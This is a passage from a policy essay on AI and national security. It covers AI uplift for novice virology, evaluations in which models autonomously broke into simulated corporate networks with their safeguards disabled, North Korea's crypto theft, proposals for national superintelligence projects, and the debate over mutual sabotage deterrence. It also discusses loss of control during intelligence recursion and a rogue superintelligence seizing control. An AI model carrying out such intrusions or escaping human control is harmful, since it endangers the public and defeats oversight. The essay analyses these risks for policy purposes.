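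All that work took place on paper or a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 of them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks related to handling viruses. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (about 5 percent) completed the core series of tasks, against five of the 76 others (nearly 7 percent), a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made things worse, to 2.62.

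As of mid-2025, AI gave beginners much better answers but little more hands-on skill. The models have improved a lot since, and a newer one that could watch someone work and correct mistakes might help more.

If this pattern holds, AI will help a lone amateur less than a program that already has laboratories and technicians, which describes North Korea better than a new cult. North Korea also has a government that other countries can threaten, and a contagious disease might kill its own people. So the rogue actors that AI helps most with biological weapons may also be the ones most likely to be deterred. A group like Aum, with scientists and money but no territory to protect, would be harder to deal with than either North Korea or a lone amateur.

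### Hacking without hackers

Novice hackers face fewer physical obstacles, because the AI can do the work itself. The AI Security Institute measures this ability on simulated company networks. It reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an entire attack on one of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and the network had weak defenses.

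AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It had stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

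The models had some advantages that a criminal might not have. A setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching for intruders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and its paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results don't reflect what the models would do for the public.

But a thief who had the weights could remove the safeguards. The test suggests that cost is now barely an obstacle to an attack, even for an actor with little money, and that most of the remaining protection comes from controlling access to the model. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI therefore tested its safeguards and security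 controls more heavily.

That protection may not last long. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking in 2025, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller gaps in 2026. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the lag at four months. AISI cautions that its comparison covers progress only up to February, before the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's poor results at hacking in the summer suggest that those jumps are harder to copy. If open models do catch up, a gang with no connection to any government could have Astra's skills for the price of a rented server. Monitoring and user limits won't help then, because they work only while a company controls access to the model.

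### What North Korea can already do

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, within minutes. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) reports that the bureau tied the theft to TraderTraitor, the group that stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that American agencies have often warned that such thefts are a major source of money for North Korea's weapons.

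AI seems to have played a fairly small part in the Binance hack. By the company's account, the breach began in June with a fake job interview, and the hackers spent months working their way toward the developers of its digital wallets (dates from The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026). They also used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

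The theft is therefore poor evidence that AI turns weak actors into strong ones, and much better evidence that North Korea is patient and good at deception. This matters for the proposed remedies because a government that can run a convincing job interview can probably also set up a company that passes an AI developer's identity checks.

It also shows that money may not be what keeps North Korea out of advanced AI. $6.3 billion would buy more than 150,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each. Even if half the money went to buildings, power and cooling, the chips bought with the rest would have more computing power than Huawei's data center at Horinger. North Korea would lose some of the money to launderers, and it is short of electricity. But its biggest problem would be finding someone to sell it the chips, which is a good argument for tracking chips.

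### Whether wide access helps defenders more

Many people in the AI industry object that keeping AI from attackers also keeps it from the people they attack. There are far more defenders than attackers, and a company that searches its own code with AI can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The UK government is testing leading models for cyber defense across the public sector, at a center described in its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

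Hendrycks and colleagues reply that defenders have to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. The argument is too pessimistic about well-run software companies, which can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. It is more convincing for a small town's water system, whose operators may not be able to install the fix even if AI finds the flaw for them.

Their reply is stronger for biology. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until that December. The company spent most of that time on trials and manufacturing, so AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved only the few days spent on design. AI may eventually shorten the trials too, and better ventilation or earlier detection would help against any disease, but none of this requires giving everyone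 a model that can design viruses.

Defenders can also get access first. The Decoder reports that AISI regards the months between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open one as time to prepare. During those months, hospitals and power companies could use the strongest models to repair their systems while attackers had only weaker ones. This answers much of the objection for software, but companies and governments would have to decide who counts as a defender.

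The United States can't prolong that period by itself, because the best open-weight models come from China. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist, and they expect Beijing to see that a ban would serve its own interests. They recall that the United States helped secure Russia's uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, since no one gains when terrorists get hold of such things. Aschenbrenner also proposes a deal with China, but only once the United States has a clear lead. If a Chinese lab published a dangerous model before then, anyone who had downloaded it would still have it when the deal was signed.

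## National projects to reach superintelligence first

People who fear a Chinese lead above everything else tend to propose combining American AI development into one project, because they think the industry is badly organized. The leading labs duplicate one another's work and bid against one another for chips. A spy only has to find the least careful lab, and no lab can stop to check its models without letting the others pass it. These problems would shrink if all the labs worked together under one authority, with the government providing security.

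### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner presents a national superintelligence project mainly as a forecast. He thinks it will happen whether people like it or not, though he also calls it the only sane option. He expects Washington to ignore AI for too long and then respond quickly and on a large scale, as it did with Covid-19 in the spring of 2020. New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. The trigger for AI might be a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs.

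Aschenbrenner thinks the government might deal with the labs as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with the labs and the big cloud companies. He doesn't expect it to send in soldiers. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He expects the project to be running by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. Companies would develop civilian uses once the danger had passed, as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

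The merger is also supposed to make AI safer. Competing labs might all rush through the intelligence explosion because they fear one another, whereas a single project well ahead of China could "spend some of our lead" on getting its systems under control. How much this improves safety depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner imagines officials wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous. A two-year lead would allow eight such delays. The best public American models probably have a lead of four to eight months now, which would allow one or two. In his example, the officials then hear that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion, so even one delay may be too risky.

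Abroad, he wants an alliance of democracies to build superintelligence together. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip industry, and other NATO members would contribute their factories. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the alliance wouldn't use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. He compares this offer to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

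Neither precedent is very encouraging. The Quebec Agreement brought British scientists into the American project, including Klaus Fuchs, who gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain built its own bomb. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved this time and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

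The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent for Aschenbrenner's offer to China. It asked countries without nuclear weapons to do without them, but let the five that had already tested them, including China, keep theirs. Aschenbrenner's offer would ask China to do without superintelligence, as the treaty asked Sweden to do without nuclear weapons.

### What Washington has done so far

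By December 2026 the American government often spoke as if The Project had begun. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). An official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, states that America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new official term also covers ordinary AI, so a promise to lead in "Super Intelligence" may not be about superintelligence in particular.

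The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the program that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The projects apply AI to subjects such as fusion, new materials and quantum computing. The article says the aim is not to train a bigger chatbot, though its headline calls the mission the Manhattan Project of the AI age.

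The Genesis Mission is in substance a large program of research grants. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP, which would be more than $120 billion in today's economy. Four American technology companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about 2 percent of GDP. The spending Aschenbrenner expected is therefore arriving, but the money is private and comes from competing companies.

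The government has also begun working more closely with AI labs. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

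At the end of September the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will coordinate federal work on AI and answer to the president and his chief of staff. By mid-October it had told the labs to report incidents and had started a 120-day period that ends in early 2027, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

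Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that national-security officials would get involved, that much of the cooperation would be "voluntary", and that there would be models that could hack, which arrived in 2026. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still rivals, and nobody has moved their researchers to a secret site. Some people want the government to be more ambitious. Frances Townsend, George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser, argued in December that the new task force should aim to win, in *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

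The forecast could still prove right. Aschenbrenner points out that the atomic bomb also began with a committee. Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium first met in October 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for initial funding of only $6,000. The full-scale effort started 26 months after that meeting, in December 1941. If the Super Intelligence Force is comparable to the uranium committee, the same delay would put the start of a full-scale effort in December 2028, at the end of the period Aschenbrenner gave.

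### The commission on China

The best-known official call for a national project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The top recommendation of the 32 in its November 2024 annual report was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission's definition of AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk, covers systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp" (presumably meaning "surpass") "the sharpest human minds at every task".

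The Commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and fund them. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* also describes this part. The secretary of defense would give the project the government's highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill its orders before those of other customers. The Commission did not say who would run the program or what the United States would do with AGI once it had it.

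The Commission's recommendations also left out AI safety. They asked Congress to look into the safety testing of consumer products imported from China, but not into whether Americans could control the AGI they were racing to build. Congress would have been funding a race with no provision for slowing or stopping it, though the omission doesn't prove that the Commission's members thought AI was safe.

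One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, defended the idea by arguing that the countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This first-mover argument depends on there being a rival who might move first. The evidence through 2026 is mostly against a state-led Chinese sprint to superintelligence, but Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

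### SCSP's moonshots

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that America was not prepared to compete with China in AI, and urged the government to raise its spending on nondefense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded SCSP to continue its work, and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became head of SCSP.

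SCSP's January 2025 memo still cites the old commission's report on threats that might require an American attack, such as biological weapons platforms and autonomous systems for hacking or propaganda. It also cites a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an article by Bajraktari himself for its claim that the next level of AGI would arrive in 2025.

SCSP wants the United States to win the AGI competition with China and "secure dominance for the next century". According to SCSP, America had nearly nine times as much private AI investment as China in 2023 and half of the world's largest data centers, while China generated twice as much electricity and its government had pledged at least twice as much to its chip industry. SCSP also thought China was better organized, mainly because two research institutes in Beijing openly aim for AGI, while Washington had no national program with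 that name. But the institutes were a poor guide to where the competition would come from, since the Chinese models that have since worried Americans came mostly from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

SCSP proposes running several "moonshot" programs in parallel. It reasons that AGI doesn't depend on hardware alone, so the country can make several attempts and improve the odds that one succeeds. Its most concrete proposal is a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. The president's AI czar would oversee it and a general would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the program that sped up the production of Covid vaccines. A steering committee would spend six months getting "multiple Manhattan-styled programs" started, and a small team of technology strategists would work for the vice president.

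To pay for this, SCSP suggests special funds for the programs and a national infrastructure bank for the data centers and power supply. The bank would offer cheap loans and loan guarantees and buy shares in projects, so that private investors would put up much of the money. SCSP calls its approach conservative and cost-effective but gives no total cost.

SCSP's protective measures mostly aim to prevent theft. It wants export controls to cover source code and training data as well as hardware designs, and wants the officials who try to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons to cover AGI too. Developers would have to meet cybersecurity standards, and universities would have to guard their research more carefully. The memo leaves open two of the hardest questions: what to do about open-source models, and how much of AGI development the government should take over. It mentions making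 AGI "safe and controllable" only once, when describing the goal of one of the Chinese institutes.

The memo's plan is less centralized than The Project, because the labs could stay separate. Warp Speed backed several vaccine makers at once, and more than one succeeded. But the steering committee would report to the president, the cluster to the president's czar, and the strategists to the vice president. The National Security Council would prepare the options for attack. The competing programs would all answer to the White House, and the memo has no proposal for who could overrule the White House.

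### How such a project could end

Hendrycks and colleagues call this approach the "Monopoly strategy" and attribute its most aggressive version to the Commission. They imagine the government sending AI chips to a compound in the American desert, where satellites could easily see it. That isn't quite fair to the Commission, which didn't mention a desert and asked for leadership in AGI, not explicitly for a monopoly. The picture is closer to that of Aschenbrenner, whose chapter ends "See you in the desert, friends." Hendrycks and colleagues' objection depends on what Beijing would think the project was for, not on where it was built.

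*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out the possible outcomes as a tree that begins with the United States deciding to launch a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. China then either sabotages the project or leaves it alone. Sabotage puts two nuclear powers in open confrontation. If China leaves it alone, one of the two countries pulls ahead and begins an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors. If the leader loses control of the recursion, the result is "omnicide", the death of everyone, no matter which country was ahead. If the leader keeps control and its AI invents a superweapon, it can crush the other country.

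A national project that succeeds without producing a superweapon also has a bad outcome. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States gets ahead and keeps control of its AI, but the AI doesn't become superintelligent or invent a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but China still treats the US attempt to gain a monopoly as a severe escalation.

The table illustrates the tree with made-up probabilities, since Hendrycks and colleagues give none. A complete American victory requires four things: China doesn't sabotage the project, the United States stays ahead, it keeps control of its AI, and the AI invents a superweapon. The table shows the results if each has a 50 percent chance and if each has a 90 percent chance. If China gets ahead, it has the same odds of keeping control and of getting a superweapon.

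| Outcome | 50 percent at each step | 90 percent at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme escalation | 63% | 18% |
| Everyone dies | 25% | 9% |
| The United States crushes China | 6% | 66% |
| China crushes the United States | 6% | 7% |

Even the optimistic estimate is a 9 percent chance of killing everyone, which is 30,000 times the risk that Arthur Compton would accept for the first atomic test. Hendrycks and colleagues are much less optimistic. They think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards. They expect that a project would typically end in extreme escalation, and they call omnicide the worst outcome they can foresee.

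The tree has no branch in which the United States wins and offers China a deal, as Aschenbrenner proposes, and none in which the leader notices trouble and slows down. It also doesn't show what happens if the United States never launches the project. If China would race anyway, Americans could face several of the same outcomes without a project of their own. If China isn't racing, a visible American project might prompt it to start.

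The original Manhattan Project is a warning that a national project can continue after the fear that motivated it proves unfounded. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that the German program was far behind, but the work at Los Alamos continued, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left.

### Eric Schmidt in both camps

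SCSP's memo and the paper Schmidt co-wrote with Hendrycks agree on much, including tighter export controls, better protection for model weights, and methods borrowed from efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. SCSP's plan for attacks on hostile AGI systems also resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But SCSP hopes cybersecurity standards will protect American AGI from sabotage, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable any American bid for monopoly.

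SCSP wants American dominance, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a bid for dominance invites attack. They also disagree about where to put the computers. SCSP would build its cluster near the capital, while Hendrycks and colleagues advise building large data centers far from cities so that an attack on the data centers wouldn't also hit residents.

SCSP could reply that its moonshots are meant to acquire AGI for national security, which is different from a single sprint to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues do want Western armed forces to adopt AI. The memo names no individual authors, so Schmidt may not agree with every line. Still, proposing several programs instead of one would probably not reassure a Chinese intelligence officer who read about American "domination" and "multiple Manhattan-styled programs."

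### The case for going ahead anyway

Aschenbrenner wrote before Hendrycks and colleagues did, but his chapter already offers a reply to most of their argument. He thinks the government will never let startups control superintelligence once it understands what they are building. He therefore sees a choice between a project that starts a couple of years early, with time to secure the labs and find competent people, and a panicked takeover in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He also denies that leaving the labs alone would be safer. If China can steal the weights, both countries could start recursive self-improvement at about the same time, and neither would have a lead that allowed time for safety work.

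He has a good point about preparation. Securing the labs and training officials would be useful even if a national project never followed, and the government could do both without merging the labs or announcing a race. Whether the project is inevitable is less clear. Washington has so far chosen agreements with separate companies, and in November Trump returned from Shenzhen talking about "joint guardrails" with China.

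Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and the government needs more time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. She quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful general-purpose AI model. The Project would have to take over companies that sell their models to the public and decide which models people could keep using, whereas the Manhattan Project made one product for one customer.

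The offer to share benefits is meant to calm other countries, but Aschenbrenner's offer to Beijing would come only after the United States was clearly winning. China would have the most reason to attack before then, while it could still stop the project. Making the offer at the start would help, though Beijing might refuse terms it didn't yet need to accept.

Aschenbrenner lists "all-out attacks by the CCP" among the threats the head of The Project would have to fend off, along with spies and a rogue superintelligence that tries to seize control. He therefore disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less about what China would do than about whether America could withstand it. He also expects the government to be late and "hamfisted". He would accept all these risks to avoid coming second, so he ranks a Chinese victory as a far greater threat.

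## Mutual assured AI malfunction: deterring any state that seeks a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues want every government to know, before it starts a superintelligence project, that its rivals would probably sabotage the project before it produced an AI monopoly. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

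"Superintelligence Strategy" presents mutual assured AI malfunction as both a prediction and a recommendation. It argues that great powers will threaten one another's AI projects anyway, so governments should agree on rules that make the threats less likely to end in war.

### Why rivals would attack

China's leaders might see two dangers in an American superintelligence project. The Americans could use the AI to dominate China if they keep control of it, and the AI could threaten everyone if they lose control. China's leaders can therefore decide to interfere without knowing which outcome is more likely. American promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would find such promises comforting. They add that even America's allies would have reason to worry about a loss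 of control.

They also think sabotage would be fairly easy. Developing a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers so large and hot that builders can't easily put them underground. Most labs have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state could protect all this, but doing so would slow its project.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the decision. Suppose China sees a 10 percent chance that the Americans would lose control, which would do China 90 units of harm, and a 90 percent chance that they would keep control, which would do it 20. The expected harm is 9 plus 18, or 27 units. Suppose also that sabotage would do China 8 units of harm, including the risk of escalation. If sabotage had a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, it would avert 16.2 units on average, about twice the harm it would do China, so it would be worth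 attempting. At a 20 percent chance, it would avert only 5.4 units, and China would do better to leave the project alone. Sabotage would break even at just under a 30 percent chance of success.

In this example, China would have a motive for sabotage even if American AI were perfectly safe. Its expected loss would fall to 20 units, and sabotage with a 60 percent chance of success would avert 12 of them, more than the 8 China would lose by attempting it. A promise not to dominate China would do more to reduce the motive, if China believed it. Only the 9 units from a loss of control would then remain, and sabotage would avert just 5.4 of them. Other numbers would give other results, but much would still depend on whether China could believe such a promise.

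Deterrence works if Washington does the same calculation, sees that China would attack, and decides not to start.

### The ladder and the rules

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder that runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities that aren't limited to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical strikes as a last resort. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down, and the attacker may not need to escalate further.

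To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments tell one another which projects would provoke an attack. Data centers that only run consumer services, for example, should be safe from attack. The paper also calls for large data centers to be built in remote places, and for inspections so that governments don't have to rely on spies alone. It recommends that states avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

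Asking a country to leave its most valuable computers open to attack has a precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

Leaving labs vulnerable is harder to reconcile with keeping AI from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want security that can stop criminal gangs but not a superpower, and AI is narrowing the gap in hacking ability between them. An AI with its safeguards off has broken into a well-secured test network for about $50, so well-funded criminals may soon be able to break into the same labs as Chinese hackers.

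### Knowing what a rival is building

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), argues that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both this critique and his reply.) Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but AI also improves through better algorithms, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. China would have to watch at least a dozen American labs developing leading models, many of them at several sites. Governments would also spread false information to make their own projects look less advanced.

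A state could see a sprint to superintelligence where there is none, or miss a real one. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington taking this for such a sprint. If Washington missed a real sprint, it might never get another chance to stop one, so it would be tempted to attack in doubtful cases. China would know this and might attack first.

The made-up numbers give a rough idea of how much doubt a government might tolerate. Suppose China isn't sure whether the American project is a bid for monopoly, and would gain nothing by sabotaging a project that isn't. With a 60 percent chance of success and a cost of 8 units, China would still come out slightly ahead by attacking when it saw an even chance that the bid was real. In such cases it would attack a harmless project half the time.

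Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on one another and panic with or without written rules, and that inspections would give them better information.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the problem would disappear if governments ignored MAIM. But a strategy that involves attacks requires better information than one that doesn't, and the information is still poor. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site was about four times its lowest. An intelligence agency could probably do better, but even an exact count wouldn't show whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Congress seems to want better information too. According to Defense.info, the latest defense authorization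 act requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to assess adversaries' AI.

### Where to draw the line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A country could advance toward superintelligence in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack.

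Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a threshold, which is intelligence recursion. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation with no people involved.

David Abecassis thinks a state that waited for recursion would act far too late. He argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, that such a state would have almost no margin for error, because the AI would already be good enough to improve itself and might do so faster than spies could report. He also expects trouble with a slightly earlier threshold. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance how capable a model is, when developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and often find ways to make a model more capable after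 training it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But labs may approach recursion so gradually that nobody can say when it began. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that its early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

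If AI did its share of research instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed, automating 90 percent of the work would make research ten times faster, and automating 99 percent would make it a hundred times faster. Most of the danger would come from automating the last few percent, and a spy might not be able to tell a lab at 90 percent from one at 99.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws influence what people do even when they use vague words like "reasonable". If talks fail, a state can use a mild act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

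The power grid shows that a vague threat can work, but everyone would notice a national blackout. Under MAIM, by contrast, Washington might not know exactly what Beijing had forbidden, and Beijing might not know whether Washington had done it.

Inspections could help with the second problem, but Abecassis points out that the plan for getting them is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspectors. But the threat is convincing only if a government can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it needs inspectors to do so. The government could threaten something other than the secret AI project, such as ordinary data centers, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

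He would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering too many of them in one place. Governments can see factories and data centers, so they could enforce such a limit, but it would also delay many of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say the inspections they propose could also support earlier thresholds if recursion turned out to be too late. MAIM would then come close to an agreement not to build advanced AI at all.

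### Whether sabotage would only cause delay

In the month that *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, three RAND researchers questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. In a passage of *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that halting a program is about as bad for a state as having a rival wreck it, since the state loses the program either way. If sabotage succeeds 60 percent of the time, a state that goes ahead still has a 40 percent chance of keeping its project, which it would certainly lose by giving in.

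A state that gives in may get something in return, though, if its rival halts too. It would also avoid any further escalation by that rival.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would wreck a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. If someone tampers with an AI model, its developers can return to an earlier saved version. In tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. He had not yet seen even military strikes halt AI development in an exercise.

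In the made-up example, a 60 percent chance of removing only a third of the danger would avert 5.4 units, the same as a 20 percent chance of stopping the project completely. Sabotage wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would have to avert more than 8 units.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. That state would have to spend money and effort on protection that it could have spent on research. If rivals tied their threats specifically to recursion, the state might choose a less dangerous method. And if it fortified its data centers and refused to talk, other governments would at least know its intentions.

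How much a delay matters depends on the size of the leader's advantage. A six-month delay could erase most or all of the current American lead. That would reduce the danger of an American monopoly, unless the United States was delaying China by just as much. A delay does less to reduce the danger of losing control, because somebody would have to use those months to make AI safer, and a government under attack might use them to strengthen its defenses instead.

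### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the Trump administration's nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that nuclear war was a worse risk than American domination. If Washington guessed this, it could treat their threat of sabotage as a bluff. In the made-up example, an American threat of retaliation that raised China's expected loss from 8 units to over 16.2 would be enough to deter sabotage.

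Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND commentary's view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The commentary warned that each side would watch the other so nervously that it could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

There may be less danger of war if leaders don't take superintelligence seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that they may dismiss it as science fiction, and that it's hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

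The leading state might also start the war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might fight to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A country close to superintelligence that expected sabotage would have a reason to disable the saboteurs first.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage by its rivals as self-defense. They think escalation is unavoidable without some cooperation, and that a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stopping or stealing a rival's AI. They therefore consider an escalation ladder that starts with limited steps safer than having no ladder. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect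 opinion to change, as it did about nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Their example of preemption is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. It shows that governments do attack projects they fear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so data centers are no longer unthinkable targets, but those countries have no nuclear weapons either. When the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program, it held back even though China had no nuclear weapons yet.

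MAIM's milder options may not last, because AI might make networks and buildings so secure that covert sabotage stops working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM would then depend entirely on threats of military attack, which would be dangerously unstable. That risk gives governments another reason to follow the rule against hardening, though a government that feared attack would have a stronger reason to break it.

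### How much the nuclear comparison proves

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a country promises to retaliate if attacked, so an attacker has nothing to gain, whereas under MAIM it promises to attack before its rival finishes building superintelligence. Mazarr argues that this reverses Cold War logic, because peace then depended on neither side being able to profit from a first strike.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the Cold War logic in a formula. A nuclear first strike makes sense only if the prize is at least

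(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

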